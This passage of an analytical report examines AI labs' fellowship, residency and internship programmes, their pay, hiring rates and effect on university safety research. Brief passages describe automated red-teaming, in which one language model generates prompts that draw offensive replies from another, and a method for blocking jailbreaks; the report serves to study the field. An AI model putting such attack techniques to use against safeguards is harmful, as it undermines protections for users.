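OpenAI hired far more directly from its Fellows programme. The first six Fellows, who included people with backgrounds in theoretical physics and bioengineering, finished in 2018, and OpenAI hired "a number" of them. In May 2019 it announced that it had hired all six members of the next class. If "a number" means at least two, OpenAI hired at least eight of its first twelve Fellows.

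The programme's design made this likely. Each Fellow worked on a project in an OpenAI research team, and Schiavo and colleagues described the second class as going from beginners to "core OpenAI contributor" in six months. Twelve people are too few to establish a general rate, but the result fits the expectation that apprentices stay where they trained if the company has room for them.

Safety was a small part of the early projects. Among the first Fellows, Sam McCandlish studied the tradeoff between how much experience and how much training time a system needs to reach a given score. Yilun Du worked on energy-based models, a kind of generative model that scores how plausible an image is. Both projects mainly aimed to make AI work better.

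By 2021 the Scholars programme had doubled in length to six months, and its topics had come to include AI safety. OpenAI (2021) listed eight topics that its nine Scholars had explored. Among the others were scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they get bigger, and summarisation from human feedback, in which a model learns to write better summaries from people's judgements. Training on human feedback later became a standard way of making models behave as people want, so at least some of that class learned a technique with a direct use in safety work.

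When it announced the new Residency for 2022, OpenAI said it had made more than 20 full-time hires through its mentorship programmes in three years. These hires made up one in six of its technical staff, which implies a total of somewhat over 120. OpenAI did not say how many people had taken part in the programmes, so the share of participants it hired cannot be calculated from these figures.

### From widening the field to finding staff

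In the same announcement, OpenAI described the Residency as "a pathway to a full-time role at OpenAI". The stated purpose had changed from benefiting the field to recruiting for the company. OpenAI still planned to make a special effort to hear from underrepresented groups, but it no longer reserved places for them as it had for the 2018 Scholars.

This was less of a change for the Fellows programme, which had always favoured people who could stay. In effect, OpenAI merged Scholars, which served the field, with Fellows, which served recruitment, and kept the recruitment aim. Memory of Scholars' original purpose seems to have faded inside the company too. At an information session in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2025), Jackie Hehir, the residency's manager, described Scholars as a programme for people pursuing PhDs or other higher degrees. The 2018 call had no such requirement and told applicants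 it was a myth that they needed a PhD to work in AI.

Hehir said OpenAI hoped people in the Residency would stay, and that it expected to hire a little over 30 residents that year. She said not all of them would receive a permanent offer, but the conversion rate was "really high", and everyone who had received an offer had accepted it. Fortune reported in July 2025 that nearly every resident who performed well got an offer. Its article drew on the same kind of information session, so it isn't independent confirmation, and the claim excludes an unknown number of residents who didn't perform well.

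The claim about acceptances is the most useful one for judging whether residents returned to universities. If it is accurate, no resident up to August 2024 had turned down a job at OpenAI to go to a university, so any who did go had no offer from OpenAI.

The admission rules help explain this. Hehir told applicants to think hard about whether they were ready to leave their previous field. She had employed people who held assistant professorships or were on the tenure track, the path to a permanent university post, but they had to take formal leave first. They could return to their universities afterwards, but judging by her figures, nobody with an offer did. She also suggested that, with AI moving so fast, the residency might "supplement or replace" a PhD for some people, which would give universities reason to see the programme as a competitor.

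Hart Andrin, a resident who spoke at the same session, had been a quantitative researcher at hedge funds. He thought that without the residency he would probably have stayed in finance or perhaps gone into academic mathematics.

The pay also suggests that the residency is a recruiting tool. Scholars in 2018 received $22,500 for three months. A resident in 2025 earned $105,000 for six months, more than twice as much per month, with full staff benefits and help moving to San Francisco. Salaries for 30 residents would total roughly $3 million a year. Fortune compared this with reports that Meta was offering individual OpenAI researchers signing bonuses of more than $100 million. By comparison, training 30 people from physics or neuroscience is a cheap way to find a few exceptional ones.

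OpenAI's descriptions moved in the same direction, from what a resident lacks to what the company is looking for. An undated announcement, copied into the community forum thread *AI Researcher residency at OpenAI*, said the programme would help "bridge the knowledge gap" for researchers from fields such as maths and physics. By December 2025, the goal in OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) was to build a "talent discovery engine".

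A full copy of the posting for the 2026 class, on a job board, shows that OpenAI wanted residents who were open to staying but promised only that some might be considered for permanent roles, depending on their performance and business needs. Hehir had made staying sound much more likely, so her 2024 figures may not describe that class. The posting also invited start-up founders, self-taught engineers and winners of maths or programming competitions, whereas in 2024 Hehir had mainly wanted people with an established research career in another science. Founders and self-taught engineers usually have no university post to go back to.

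It is unclear how many residents do safety research. The staffing view depends on residents ending up on safety teams, but nothing OpenAI has published about the Residency shows how often they do. Hehir said she matched people to teams partly by interest, giving safety and model architecture design as examples. But a team also needed room for a new person, and residents could join any part of the research organisation, including the groups that built video and image generators.

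### First jobs and later ones

Every figure so far covers what people did when a programme ended or soon after. A few people's careers changed a lot after that.

Melody Guan left the Google Brain residency in 2017 for a PhD at Stanford. By 2024 she was doing safety research at OpenAI, where she was the first author of *Deliberative Alignment*, a paper on training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. A 2017 survey of the residency's alumni would have correctly recorded her as a PhD student, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know where alumni ended up, because it would have missed her later move to a frontier lab and into safety research.

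Raffel, by contrast, chose Google over a postdoc in 2017 but later returned to academia as a professor, first at the University of North Carolina and then at the University of Toronto. Under the academic-loss view, he would have counted as a departure, but he was away for only a few years and came back with experience of large-scale research that few of his colleagues could have gained at a university.

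Du and McCandlish were both in the first class of OpenAI Fellows. Du later earned a doctorate at MIT and joined the faculty at Harvard. McCandlish worked at OpenAI and then left to help found Anthropic. A table that grouped all frontier labs in one column would not show his move from apprentice at one company to co-founder of its rival.

Jonathan Ward was both a Scholar and a Fellow at OpenAI, then left and later came back. The announcement of the Residency described him as "returning to OpenAI in 2022" to join its Alignment team full-time. A count taken while he was away would have missed the hire that best supports the staffing view, because he
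came back specifically to work on safety. Ward said the programmes gave him a mentor, access to OpenAI's tools and a quicker route to interesting research questions.

The other two alumni in that announcement had gone into different work. Christine McLeavey, then under the name Christine Payne, was one of the eight original Scholars and later became a Fellow. By the time of the announcement she managed the Multimodal team, which worked on models that handle more than one kind of data. Christina Kim, a 2021 Scholar, had become a software engineer on the Applied AI team. So one of the three had joined a safety team, but OpenAI chose them to advertise a route to a job and was unlikely to feature people who had left for a university.

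People who become professors or found companies are much easier to trace than those who leave research, so Guan, Raffel, Du and McCandlish are not a representative sample. Their careers do show that people move in both directions between universities and labs, and that these moves can take years. Tracing everyone in Google's first class would mean following only 27 people.

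## PhD internships: students who return to their universities, and for how long

Of the five routes, only the PhD internship includes a planned return to university. But the student may go back for several years or only a few months, depending on how far through the degree they are.

### From the university to the lab and back

Students apply to Google with a CV and a transcript, and Google considers each student for all its research teams, including Google DeepMind, Google Research and Google Cloud. If a team wants a student, one of its members becomes the student's host. Google DeepMind asks for at least four days a week in person. For the 2026 US placements, Google offers $113,000 to $150,000 a year, so a full-time intern would earn at least about $26,000 over the shortest placement, which lasts 12 weeks.

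During the internship, the student works under the company's rules and normally needs its approval to publish. The company owns the models and data, and the student usually loses access to its systems when the internship ends. The university supervisor may give advice and sometimes becomes a co-author, but does not run the project.

Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's main team working on severe harms from AI. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (2025), he compared research at Google with his own PhD. He found that experiments took longer to repeat at Google and that software libraries were more often broken, mostly because he had never needed massive amounts of computing as a student. He wrote that Google "makes everything medium hard", including both things that are impossible elsewhere and things that are normally easy. He thought outside tools were faster for research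 on a tiny model that fits on one GPU.

A newcomer with 12 weeks could need a good part of them to learn such a system. The time is best spent on work that only a lab can do, which Shah wants his own team to favour. His examples were research that uses a lot of computing, needs the weights of the best models (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run or alter it), or benefits from confidential knowledge about the research frontier. By July 2026 the team was encouraging staff who valued outside research to advise people elsewhere. Farquhar and Shah (2026) explained in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that many of their project ideas gain little from being inside a frontier lab, so it can be better to pursue them outside one.

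This makes sense for the lab but is awkward for universities, because the more an intern's project depends on what only the lab has, the less of it they can continue after returning. A student could continue a project on small open models, but could probably have done it without the internship. Students do return with a better sense of which problems matter, which is what Gleave and colleagues hoped they would get from a stay with an industry safety team.

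### Going back for a year, or for longer

OpenAI's 2019 internship, for final-year students who could start work within a year, shows how briefly interns can return to their universities. It was open to undergraduates as well as PhD students, and OpenAI wanted strong engineers who had already produced scientific work, preferably as first or sole author. Interns started in May and stayed for at least three months, doing their own research and contributing to large projects such as the company's work on robotics. An intern could be back at OpenAI as an employee by the following summer. At university, they would have had time to finish a thesis, but little time to start a new line of research or help younger students with one.

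OpenAI also ran an early round of admissions, in which students who applied by the start of November heard back before the end of the year. American universities use early admissions to secure applicants before their rivals do. OpenAI's early round would have had a similar effect, though OpenAI did not explain why it ran one.

Google now has two schemes for PhD students, with different implications for how long they return to their universities. It prefers Student Researchers who will return to their degree. The rule against converting these posts into jobs also appears in Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026*, so it isn't limited to one season. The rule is probably the strongest protection for universities in any of these programmes. But the terms don't prevent a former Student Researcher from applying to Google after graduating, and by then they will know people there.

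Google's other scheme is a full-time research internship of 12 to 14 weeks. Google intends the summer 2027 places for students in their penultimate year, so a typical intern would return to university for about one more year. The posting has no rule against conversion. Google asks these interns to "develop and execute a research agenda", which suggests more independence than joining a host's existing project, although a summer is a short time to do both.

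OpenAI explicitly links internships to hiring. Its *Emerging Talent* lists them alongside residencies and entry-level jobs under the words "Start your career at OpenAI".

### Which labs offer safety placements

Google DeepMind used to advertise a safety internship in London, *Research Scientist Intern 2023 (Safety)*, for PhD students in any technical field. It lasted 16 to 20 weeks, with no fixed start month. Interns were to look for ways current and future AI systems might fail, and to develop solutions. They could do experiments or theory, but had to coordinate their work with "the team's broader technical agenda". DeepMind also expected them to present their findings to collaborators outside the company.

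The 2026 terms are less specific. Google puts applicants for Student Researcher posts into one pool and does not mention a safety stream. Its posting for summer 2027 lists AI, privacy, computer architecture and many other subjects, but not safety. Farquhar and Shah were recruiting only permanent staff in July 2026. Google DeepMind also circulated an undated *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form*, only to gauge interest among enrolled students who wanted to work in London on machine learning, safety, security and privacy. A student can presumably still join a safety team there if someone on that team has a project and wants to host an intern.

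OpenAI's recent research internship had little to do with safety. The *Software Engineer Systems Research Intern* was a summer 2026 post in San Francisco, paying $67 an hour, for PhD students who study subjects like databases, networking, compilers or systems security. It belonged to the part of OpenAI that builds products. The listed tasks included publishing the research in journals and conferences, according to a copy of the posting on another job board, which is a clearer commitment to publication than Google makes.

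Anthropic tells applicants in *Shape how AI meets the world* that it doesn't currently offer internships. It needs interns less than a company that recruits mainly through doctoral programmes, because about half of its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no machine learning experience when they joined. Science and engineering students can spend a few months alongside its research teams as STEM Fellows, but Anthropic created that programme to help build an AI scientist. Its programme for safety research is the Fellows Program.

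| Programme | Who can apply | Length | Pay | Safety placement? | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI internship (2019) | Final-year PhD students and undergraduates | At least 3 months | Not stated | None named | Free to start work within a year |
| DeepMind safety internship (2023) | PhD students in a technical field | 16–20 weeks | Not stated | Yes | No stated condition |
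| Google Student Researcher (2026) | PhD students, preferably returning to the degree | 12–24 weeks at Google DeepMind | $113,000–150,000 a year | Possible, not promised | No conversion to a job |
| Google Research Intern (2027) | PhD students in their penultimate year | 12–14 weeks | $118,000–157,000 a year | None named | About a year of the degree left |
| OpenAI systems internship (2026) | PhD students in computing | Summer | $67 an hour | No | No stated condition |
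| Anthropic | No internships | – | – | – | – |

As of October 2026, none of the three labs seems to advertise a doctoral internship specifically in safety. This is a gap for anyone who wants labs to send safety research back to universities. The two labs with newer safety fellowships are focusing on people who mostly won't have a degree to go back and finish.

### Three students who interned at DeepMind

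David Krueger, Adam Gleave and Ethan Perez worked at DeepMind as doctoral students, and each has since gone to a different kind of employer.

Krueger is the clearest case of a return. In 2018, while he was a PhD student in Montreal and working as an intern, he co-wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* with Jan Leike of DeepMind and others. The paper proposed that an AI system should learn what its user wants from the user's feedback and then train to achieve it. When a task became too hard for the user to judge, other AI systems trained in the same way would help judge it. Krueger later took a faculty post at Cambridge and then became a professor in Montreal. He now supervises doctoral students and is one of the more outspoken academic critics of the AI companies.

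Gleave was a PhD student at Berkeley, where Stuart Russell supervised him. His DeepMind project became *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, which gives a way to measure how much two reward functions differ without training a system on either. A reward function is the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training. Russell and Leike were both co-authors, so in this case the supervisor stayed involved and the paper was joint work between Berkeley and DeepMind. After his PhD, Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit.

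Perez was a PhD student at New York University when he led *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* as an intern at DeepMind. He and his colleagues used one language model to write test questions for another, and found tens of thousands of offensive replies that human testers would have needed far longer to collect. This work was hard to do at a university at the time, because the chatbot they tested had 280 billion parameters and was not public. Perez then joined Anthropic rather than DeepMind, which complicates the idea of an internship as an extended job interview.

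One of the three went to a university, one to a nonprofit and one to a lab. Like the early residents and Fellows discussed above, they are too prominent to be a representative sample.

All three also interned before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, at a time when labs paid less and published more freely. A student who interns in 2026 has more reason to join a lab and may be able to publish less of their internship work.

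Labs can also hire from academic safety groups without an internship. Shah did his doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) on systems that have to learn a person's goals in order to help, and then joined DeepMind's safety team. If he had interned there first, people might have credited the internship for a move he made anyway.

### What new PhDs do anyway

Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go into industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives two figures for 2024, 65% and 62.75%, both based on the same 288 graduates who went into industry. The higher figure is their share of the 442 graduates who went into industry, academia (145) or government (nine). The lower figure also includes in the total about 17 graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else.

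By the higher measure, industry's share has fallen a good deal from 77% in 2022. Stanford HAI's chart shows that the number going to industry stayed flat, at 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. Its list of highlights mistakenly describes industry's share as flat.

Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the story of a brain drain, and links to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) as an example of that story. Fortune reported that 70% of new PhDs in AI-relevant subjects took private-sector jobs in 2023, and Stanford HAI's counts for that year give a similar figure of 72%. The two accounts disagree mainly about the trend, since Fortune described a huge increase over two decades and Stanford HAI described a decline over the latest two years.

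Newer data suggest that the decline in industry's share may not have lasted. Stanford HAI's figures come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends to computing departments every year. Among 63 departments and schools that have reported consistently since 2020, industry's share of new US PhDs in all computing subjects fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. If AI graduates followed the same pattern, Stanford HAI's series ends in a year when an unusually large share of them went into academia.

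The survey is also missing a lot of data. Across all the departments that responded in 2025, 935 of the 1,515 US graduates whose type of employment was known (61.7%) went to industry, but departments didn't know what another 578 had done. If all of those went to industry, the share would be 72%, and if none did, it would be 45%. Some departments don't respond at all. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) reports an average response rate of 73% for US institutions.

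A reasonable baseline is therefore that roughly 60 to 65% of new AI PhDs take a first job in industry. If someone traced 20 former safety interns after graduation, about 13 would be in industry at the 65% rate even if the internship had no effect, and chance alone could easily produce any number from 9 to 17. Detecting a modest effect would take a much larger group.

Even a large group would not show whether internships lead students into industry. The Taulbee results list graduates by sector, not by whether they had interned. Labs choose interns who already publish and write good code, and these students would probably get more industry offers than their classmates even without an internship. "Industry" also includes banks and start-ups, not just frontier labs, and a graduate whose first job is an academic postdoc may join a lab two years later.

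### Paying students to stay, and training them at Berkeley

In December 2023, OpenAI announced a one-year fellowship for graduate students, including doctoral students, who would stay in their own departments with their own supervisors and would not have to join an OpenAI team. The Superalignment Fellowship was named after OpenAI's project on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Each fellow would receive a $75,000 stipend and $75,000 for computing and research.

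For a university, this has advantages over an internship. The student doesn't leave for a summer, and the research budget pays for experiments they can continue and publish there. The stipend was lower than Google's annual rate for student researchers, but it lasted a whole year, whereas a 12-week placement at Google pays at most about $35,000. But a fellow would not get the daily contact with lab researchers that makes an internship useful. OpenAI also decided whose research to fund, so the arrangement does not address Abdalla and Abdalla's worry about industry money.

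OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which was behind the fellowship, in May 2024, about three months after applications closed. Both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Leike, had worked with Krueger and Gleave at DeepMind and went to Anthropic. The fellows still had their university departments, so they could have continued their research. There seems to be no public account of what they did next, and no sign of a second round. OpenAI's 2026 Safety Fellowship is not limited to students and runs for less than half as long.

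CHAI trains its interns at a university. CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) describes a semester in which each intern had their own research project and was mentored by one of the center's PhD students from the start of the project to publication. Interns also attended seminars and learned what doctoral study is like. Using PhD students as mentors is a good way to work around the shortage of senior supervisors, though they have less experience to pass on. One intern, Matthew Rahtz, said he was leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable".

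CHAI named nine interns from those cohorts and said what two of them did next. Chris Cundy started a PhD at Stanford and Beth Barnes took a job at DeepMind. Two more of the nine, Rahtz and Alex Turner, later worked at DeepMind too, Turner after finishing a doctorate. So at least a third of this small group worked at DeepMind, even though the programme was based at a university.

Not all of them stayed at labs, either. Barnes later founded METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, also one of the nine, began a PhD at Cambridge, supervised by Krueger, the former DeepMind intern.

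## The Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship

Anthropic planned the pilot of its Fellows Program for 10 to 15 people. By October 2026, it counted more than 200 fellows and had hired over 35% of those in past cohorts. It also reported that many others had gone to do safety work elsewhere, but did not say how many were at universities. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship began in September 2026, and its first fellows will not finish until February 2027.

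### From application to paper

For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, candidates applied through Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley that supports AI safety research. Anthropic called it the programme's official recruiting partner, and it managed the applications and interviews. Candidates supplied references, took technical assessments and discussed research. They had to be fluent in Python, free to work full-time for four months, and already allowed to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because Anthropic did not sponsor visas for fellows.

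Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program did not need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience. Successful fellows have come from fields including physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Rumage (2026) writes in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* that a relevant work history still improves an applicant's chances.

Anthropic then matches each fellow with a project and a mentor. The potential mentors for 2026 included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Ethan Perez, the former DeepMind intern. In the pilot, Anthropic promised weekly research meetings, with discussion over Slack in between. Fellows could use workspaces in Berkeley or London, which they shared with other safety researchers, and they occasionally visited Anthropic's offices.

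The programme has become shorter and better paid. Pilot fellows received $2,100 a week for six months, or about $55,000 in total. In 2026 the stipend was $3,850 a week for four months, which Rumage puts at a little over $65,000. The research budget rose from about $10,000 a month per fellow to about $15,000, so the total stayed at roughly $60,000. Fellows in 2026 had two months less to finish a paper, unless Anthropic granted an extension.

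Pay may be rising again. A copy of Anthropic's posting for January 2027 lists pay of $4,615 a week in the economics and policy stream. It is unclear whether safety fellows will get the same.

The research budget is generous by university standards. Five months of it would equal a full year of research funding under OpenAI's earlier Superalignment Fellowship. A fellow who moved to a university could keep using the same models but might not be able to afford experiments on the same scale.

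### Outside the company, with public tools

Fellows work with open models and public interfaces, partly because they are not on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic required this for every project in the pilot, but by 2026 it had relaxed the rule to say that fellows "primarily" work this way.

Working with public tools makes it easier to publish, because a fellow who studies an open model has much less confidential information to protect than an intern inside a company. In its calls for applicants, Anthropic describes a public output as the goal and does not mention any right to delay or block publication, though a fellow's contract could still contain one.

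Anthropic can also gain a good deal from fellows even if it never hires them, because it can use their results. One fellow developed a method that blocks whole classes of new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes this method as a key component of the safeguards it used for ASL-3, one of the levels in its safety policy.

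### What the percentages count

Anthropic has published several success rates for the programme. They look similar, but they cover different groups of fellows and sometimes different outcomes.

| Source and date | Fellows covered | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot announcement, December 2024 | 10–15 planned | Aim: a first-author or joint first-author paper each | No guarantee of an offer |
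| Programme post for the May and July 2026 cohorts | First cohort | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% joined |
| Job posting for the same cohorts, deadline 12 January 2026 | Previous cohorts | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received an offer |
| Rumage, June 2026 | First cohort for papers, previous cohorts for jobs | Over 80% produced papers | 25–50% received an offer |
| Programme post for the January 2027 cohort | More than 200 since early 2025; past cohorts for jobs | Over 65% published work | Over 35% joined |

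In its programme post for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic wrote that over 40% of the first cohort had joined the company, according to an unofficial copy of the post. In the job posting for the same cohorts, Anthropic wrote that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received an offer. Both statements can be true if nearly everyone with an offer accepted it; otherwise, one is loosely worded.

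The 80% figure for papers also refers to different cohorts in different sources. It covered the first cohort in the programme post and "previous cohorts" in the job posting. A later description, which the University of Chicago reproduces for its graduate students, limits it to "one of our earlier cohorts", so it is safer to treat 80% as one good cohort's result than as the programme's usual rate.

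That cohort was probably small. If it had the planned 10 to 15 people, "over 40%" would be about five to seven hires, and one hire more or less would change the rate by seven to ten percentage points. The later figure of 35% is therefore not evidence that Anthropic became less keen to hire fellows or fellows less keen to join.

The publication rate fell from over 80% to over 65%, possibly because the later figure includes fellows who are still working on their projects. Of 200 fellows, 65% is 130. If only 160 had finished, including all 130 who published, the rate among finishers would be 81%, about the same as in the first cohort. The two measures may also differ, since a blog post could count as "published work" and an unpublished manuscript could count under "produced papers".

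The hiring figure has the opposite problem, because it covers only "past cohorts" and Anthropic does not give their size. Fellows who started in July 2026 would not finish until November, and Rumage reported that another cohort was due to begin in late September or October. A good number of the 200 had therefore probably not finished when Anthropic calculated the rate. The number of hires depends heavily on how many had:

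| Fellows in past cohorts | Joined Anthropic, at 35% | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 42 | 78 |
| 160 | 56 | 104 |
| 200 | 70 | 130 |

The true number of hires would be slightly higher in each row, because Anthropic wrote "over 35%". Anthropic also does not explain whether its total of 200 fellows covers all five of the programme's current streams, some of which are outside safety.

### Where the other two-thirds went

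Anthropic says of the rest only that it had "supported many more fellows to work full-time on safety at other organizations". This could mean that more fellows went elsewhere than joined Anthropic, or just that a fair number went elsewhere. The other organisations could be universities, nonprofits, government bodies or rival labs. If some fellows joined OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the share working at frontier labs is higher than 35%.

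Anthropic has not published a count of fellows at universities, and nobody else seems to have made one. But its percentages put some limits on how many there could be.

If exactly 65% of fellows published and exactly 35% joined Anthropic, and both rates apply to the same people, then at least 30% published but did not join, since no more than 35% could have done both. Those fellows would have produced public research and taken their experience elsewhere. This is probably the best numerical support the programme offers for the field-building view.

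Rumage's range for job offers suggests why people left. If no more than 50% of fellows received an offer and 35% joined, at most 15% turned one down and at least half never had one. So most of those who went elsewhere probably did so because Anthropic did not offer them a job, and relatively few because they preferred a university or nonprofit. They were not necessarily weaker researchers, since a team may have had no room for them. But Anthropic had first choice of the people it trained, and other employers mostly hired from the rest.

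Some fellows have a university to return to. The pilot was open to people with coursework, and the University of Chicago's graduate school would have little reason to list the programme if its students could not join. A doctoral student could spend four months as a fellow and go back with a paper and new contacts, much as an intern would. Such a return would not appear in Anthropic's figures.

Others finish their degree just before the fellowship starts. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), from the University of Southern California's engineering school, recommends the January 2027 cohort especially to students graduating in December. These graduates will need something to do when the fellowship ends in May. Anthropic can make them an offer immediately, but American PhD programmes mostly take applications around December for the following autumn, so a fellow who decides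 on a doctorate in March 2027 would usually have to wait until autumn 2028 to start.

Anthropic aimed its pilot mainly at mid-career people, so fewer fellows from the early cohorts may have gone on to PhDs than will from later ones. An engineer in their thirties or forties is less likely to start a PhD than a 22-year-old. If Anthropic recruits more through university careers offices, there will be more fellows for whom a PhD is a realistic alternative.

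Outsiders could find out where some fellows went, because Anthropic names the people behind several projects. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, for example, worked on the open-source tool for tracing a model's internal steps, and Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian worked on the blockchain agents. But a survey based on published projects would miss the third or so of fellows who have not published, and they could well have gone to different places from those who have. Only Anthropic and its recruiting partner are likely to have the full list of fellows.

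### Is the programme meant to recruit?

Anthropic has become more open about wanting to hire fellows. For the pilot, it looked for people "excited about doing empirical AI safety research full-time, including after the Fellowship", which could describe a future professor as well as a future employee. For the 2026 cohorts, it looked for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". It presented this as one sign of a good fit, not a requirement, but an applicant set on a university career could reasonably find it discouraging.

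Anthropic considered hiring fellows from the start. In the pilot announcement, it told applicants that several of its staff had first worked with the company as outside collaborators, and that a fellow who did well might be suited to a job there. It did not guarantee an offer then or in 2026.

Anthropic has also changed how it describes the programme's purpose. Until at least January 2026, it said it had designed the programme "to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". In later descriptions, including the one on the Chicago page, the aim is "to foster AI research and engineering talent", without the word "safety". This probably reflects the addition of the other streams, but it makes the programme sound more like general recruitment.

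The programme's cost is consistent with either a recruitment or a charitable purpose. At 2026 rates, a fellow costs Anthropic about $125,000 in stipend and research budget, before benefits and mentors' time. If 35% of fellows join the company, each hire costs roughly $360,000. AI companies reportedly offer far more than this to attract one established researcher, so the programme could be worth running for recruitment alone, even without the papers. It could equally be a modest charitable expense for a company of Anthropic's size.

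The use of public tools is better evidence that the programme is meant to do more than test future employees. If that were the only aim, Anthropic would learn more by watching fellows work on its own systems, as it already does in other programmes. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes fixed-term contracts at the company's headquarters for scholars who help improve its model Claude, and Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* promises them access to internal evaluation tools. Keeping safety fellows off its internal systems may simply be a security measure, though it also makes their work easier for others to reuse.

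The programme seems to have two purposes, with recruitment becoming more important since the pilot. The early announcement is good evidence of what Anthropic hoped to do for the field, but the job posting is better evidence of whom it now chooses. Neither shows what the fellows wanted. Some could have applied because they already planned to work at Anthropic, while others could have wanted only the four months of funding and expressed interest in a job out of politeness.

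### A residency for professors

Anthropic has also adapted the fellowship for senior people. It is taking applications until 22 November 2026 for a residency aimed at professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior (staff-level) engineers. Applicants need no background in machine learning. Anthropic cites the fellowship as proof that newcomers can contribute quickly, and argues that senior people already know how to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing.

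Residents will work with frontier models for six weeks, three months or six months, on problems that Anthropic's researchers outline. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. Anthropic prefers them to work in San Francisco but allows remote work, especially on the shorter placements.

This residency could affect universities more than the fellowship does, although it will involve fewer people. A professor who spends six weeks of the summer at Anthropic could return and direct a whole research group towards safety. If the professor stays at Anthropic, the university loses a supervisor as well as a researcher, and supervisors are what newcomers to safety research most lack. Anthropic wants each resident to be able to continue full-time in AI research "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere", which allows for both outcomes. But it wants people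 who intend to move into this work full-time, and it warns them that most of its full-time research jobs require living in San Francisco. Those conditions favour people ready to leave their university.

### OpenAI's close copy

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship resembles Anthropic's in most practical respects. Fellows receive $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, the same amounts that Anthropic was offering at the time, according to *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. OpenAI left these terms out of its public announcement. The stipend comes to about $81,000 over the programme's 21 weeks.

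OpenAI also uses Constellation. It directed applicants' questions to an address there, and it offers fellows workspace in Constellation's Berkeley building, though they may work remotely. Constellation hosts Anthropic's fellows in Berkeley too, so fellows from the two programs could share a workspace with each other and with researchers from nonprofits. This probably makes it easier for fellows to hear about jobs outside the company that funds them, including at the other lab.

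Applications for the OpenAI fellowship closed on 3 May 2026. Candidates needed letters of reference, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Exame reported that those who passed the first round took technical tests and had interviews with mentors. OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July.

The visa rules could matter for universities. Exame listed the visas OpenAI would accept with work authorisation, including the J-1, which many visiting scholars hold, and the F-1 student visa. It also listed CPT and OPT, two schemes that let foreign students work in the US. CPT is for students who are still enrolled, so a fellow who used it would have a degree to go back to. OPT is mostly used after graduation. OpenAI would consider other visas case by case.

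In its announcement, OpenAI wanted research that would be "relevant to the broader research community". It did not ask for interest in working at the company or mention job offers at the end of the fellowship. This wording is closer to the field-building view than that of Anthropic's 2026 posting. But a programme's first announcement is a weak guide to what the programme becomes. Anthropic's pilot announcement also put more weight on the field than its later posting did, and OpenAI moved from widening the field to recruiting for itself when it replaced Scholars with the Residency.

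### An awkward announcement

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on social media just after noon on 6 April 2026. A few hours earlier, The New Yorker had published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings. When the journalists asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing." Farrow pointed out the timing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026).

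The announcement was probably not just a reaction to the article. OpenAI had already arranged a workspace, an application form, dates and priority topics, which would take more than a morning. It may have timed the announcement around the article, since a company usually knows when a long investigation is about to appear, but nobody has shown that it did.

A criticism that is harder to answer, made by The Next Web, is that the fellowship has outside researchers work on safety at arm's length from OpenAI and does not restore the internal teams the company has disbanded. In mid-2023, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but the team lasted less than a year. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 after the team's leader left, and in February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months.

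OpenAI's fellows cannot examine an unreleased model or argue in a meeting that it should be held back, and they leave within five months. The fellowship is therefore a poor substitute for an internal safety team. This is mainly a criticism of OpenAI's own conduct, however, and for a university, distance from the company can be an advantage.

Because OpenAI dissolved these safety teams, fewer fellows may find a suitable job there after their fellowship, and more may look to other labs, nonprofits or universities. This is speculative, because OpenAI still employs other safety researchers.

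OpenAI's first cohort started only about three weeks ago. The company does not seem to have published the number of fellows, their names or their projects.

### Whether other labs have followed

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind has a comparable fellowship. Some of its staff mentor newcomers at MATS, a nonprofit that finds and pays the participants, so a lab can support outside research there without running its own fellowship.

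## Lab staff as mentors in MATS and similar programmes

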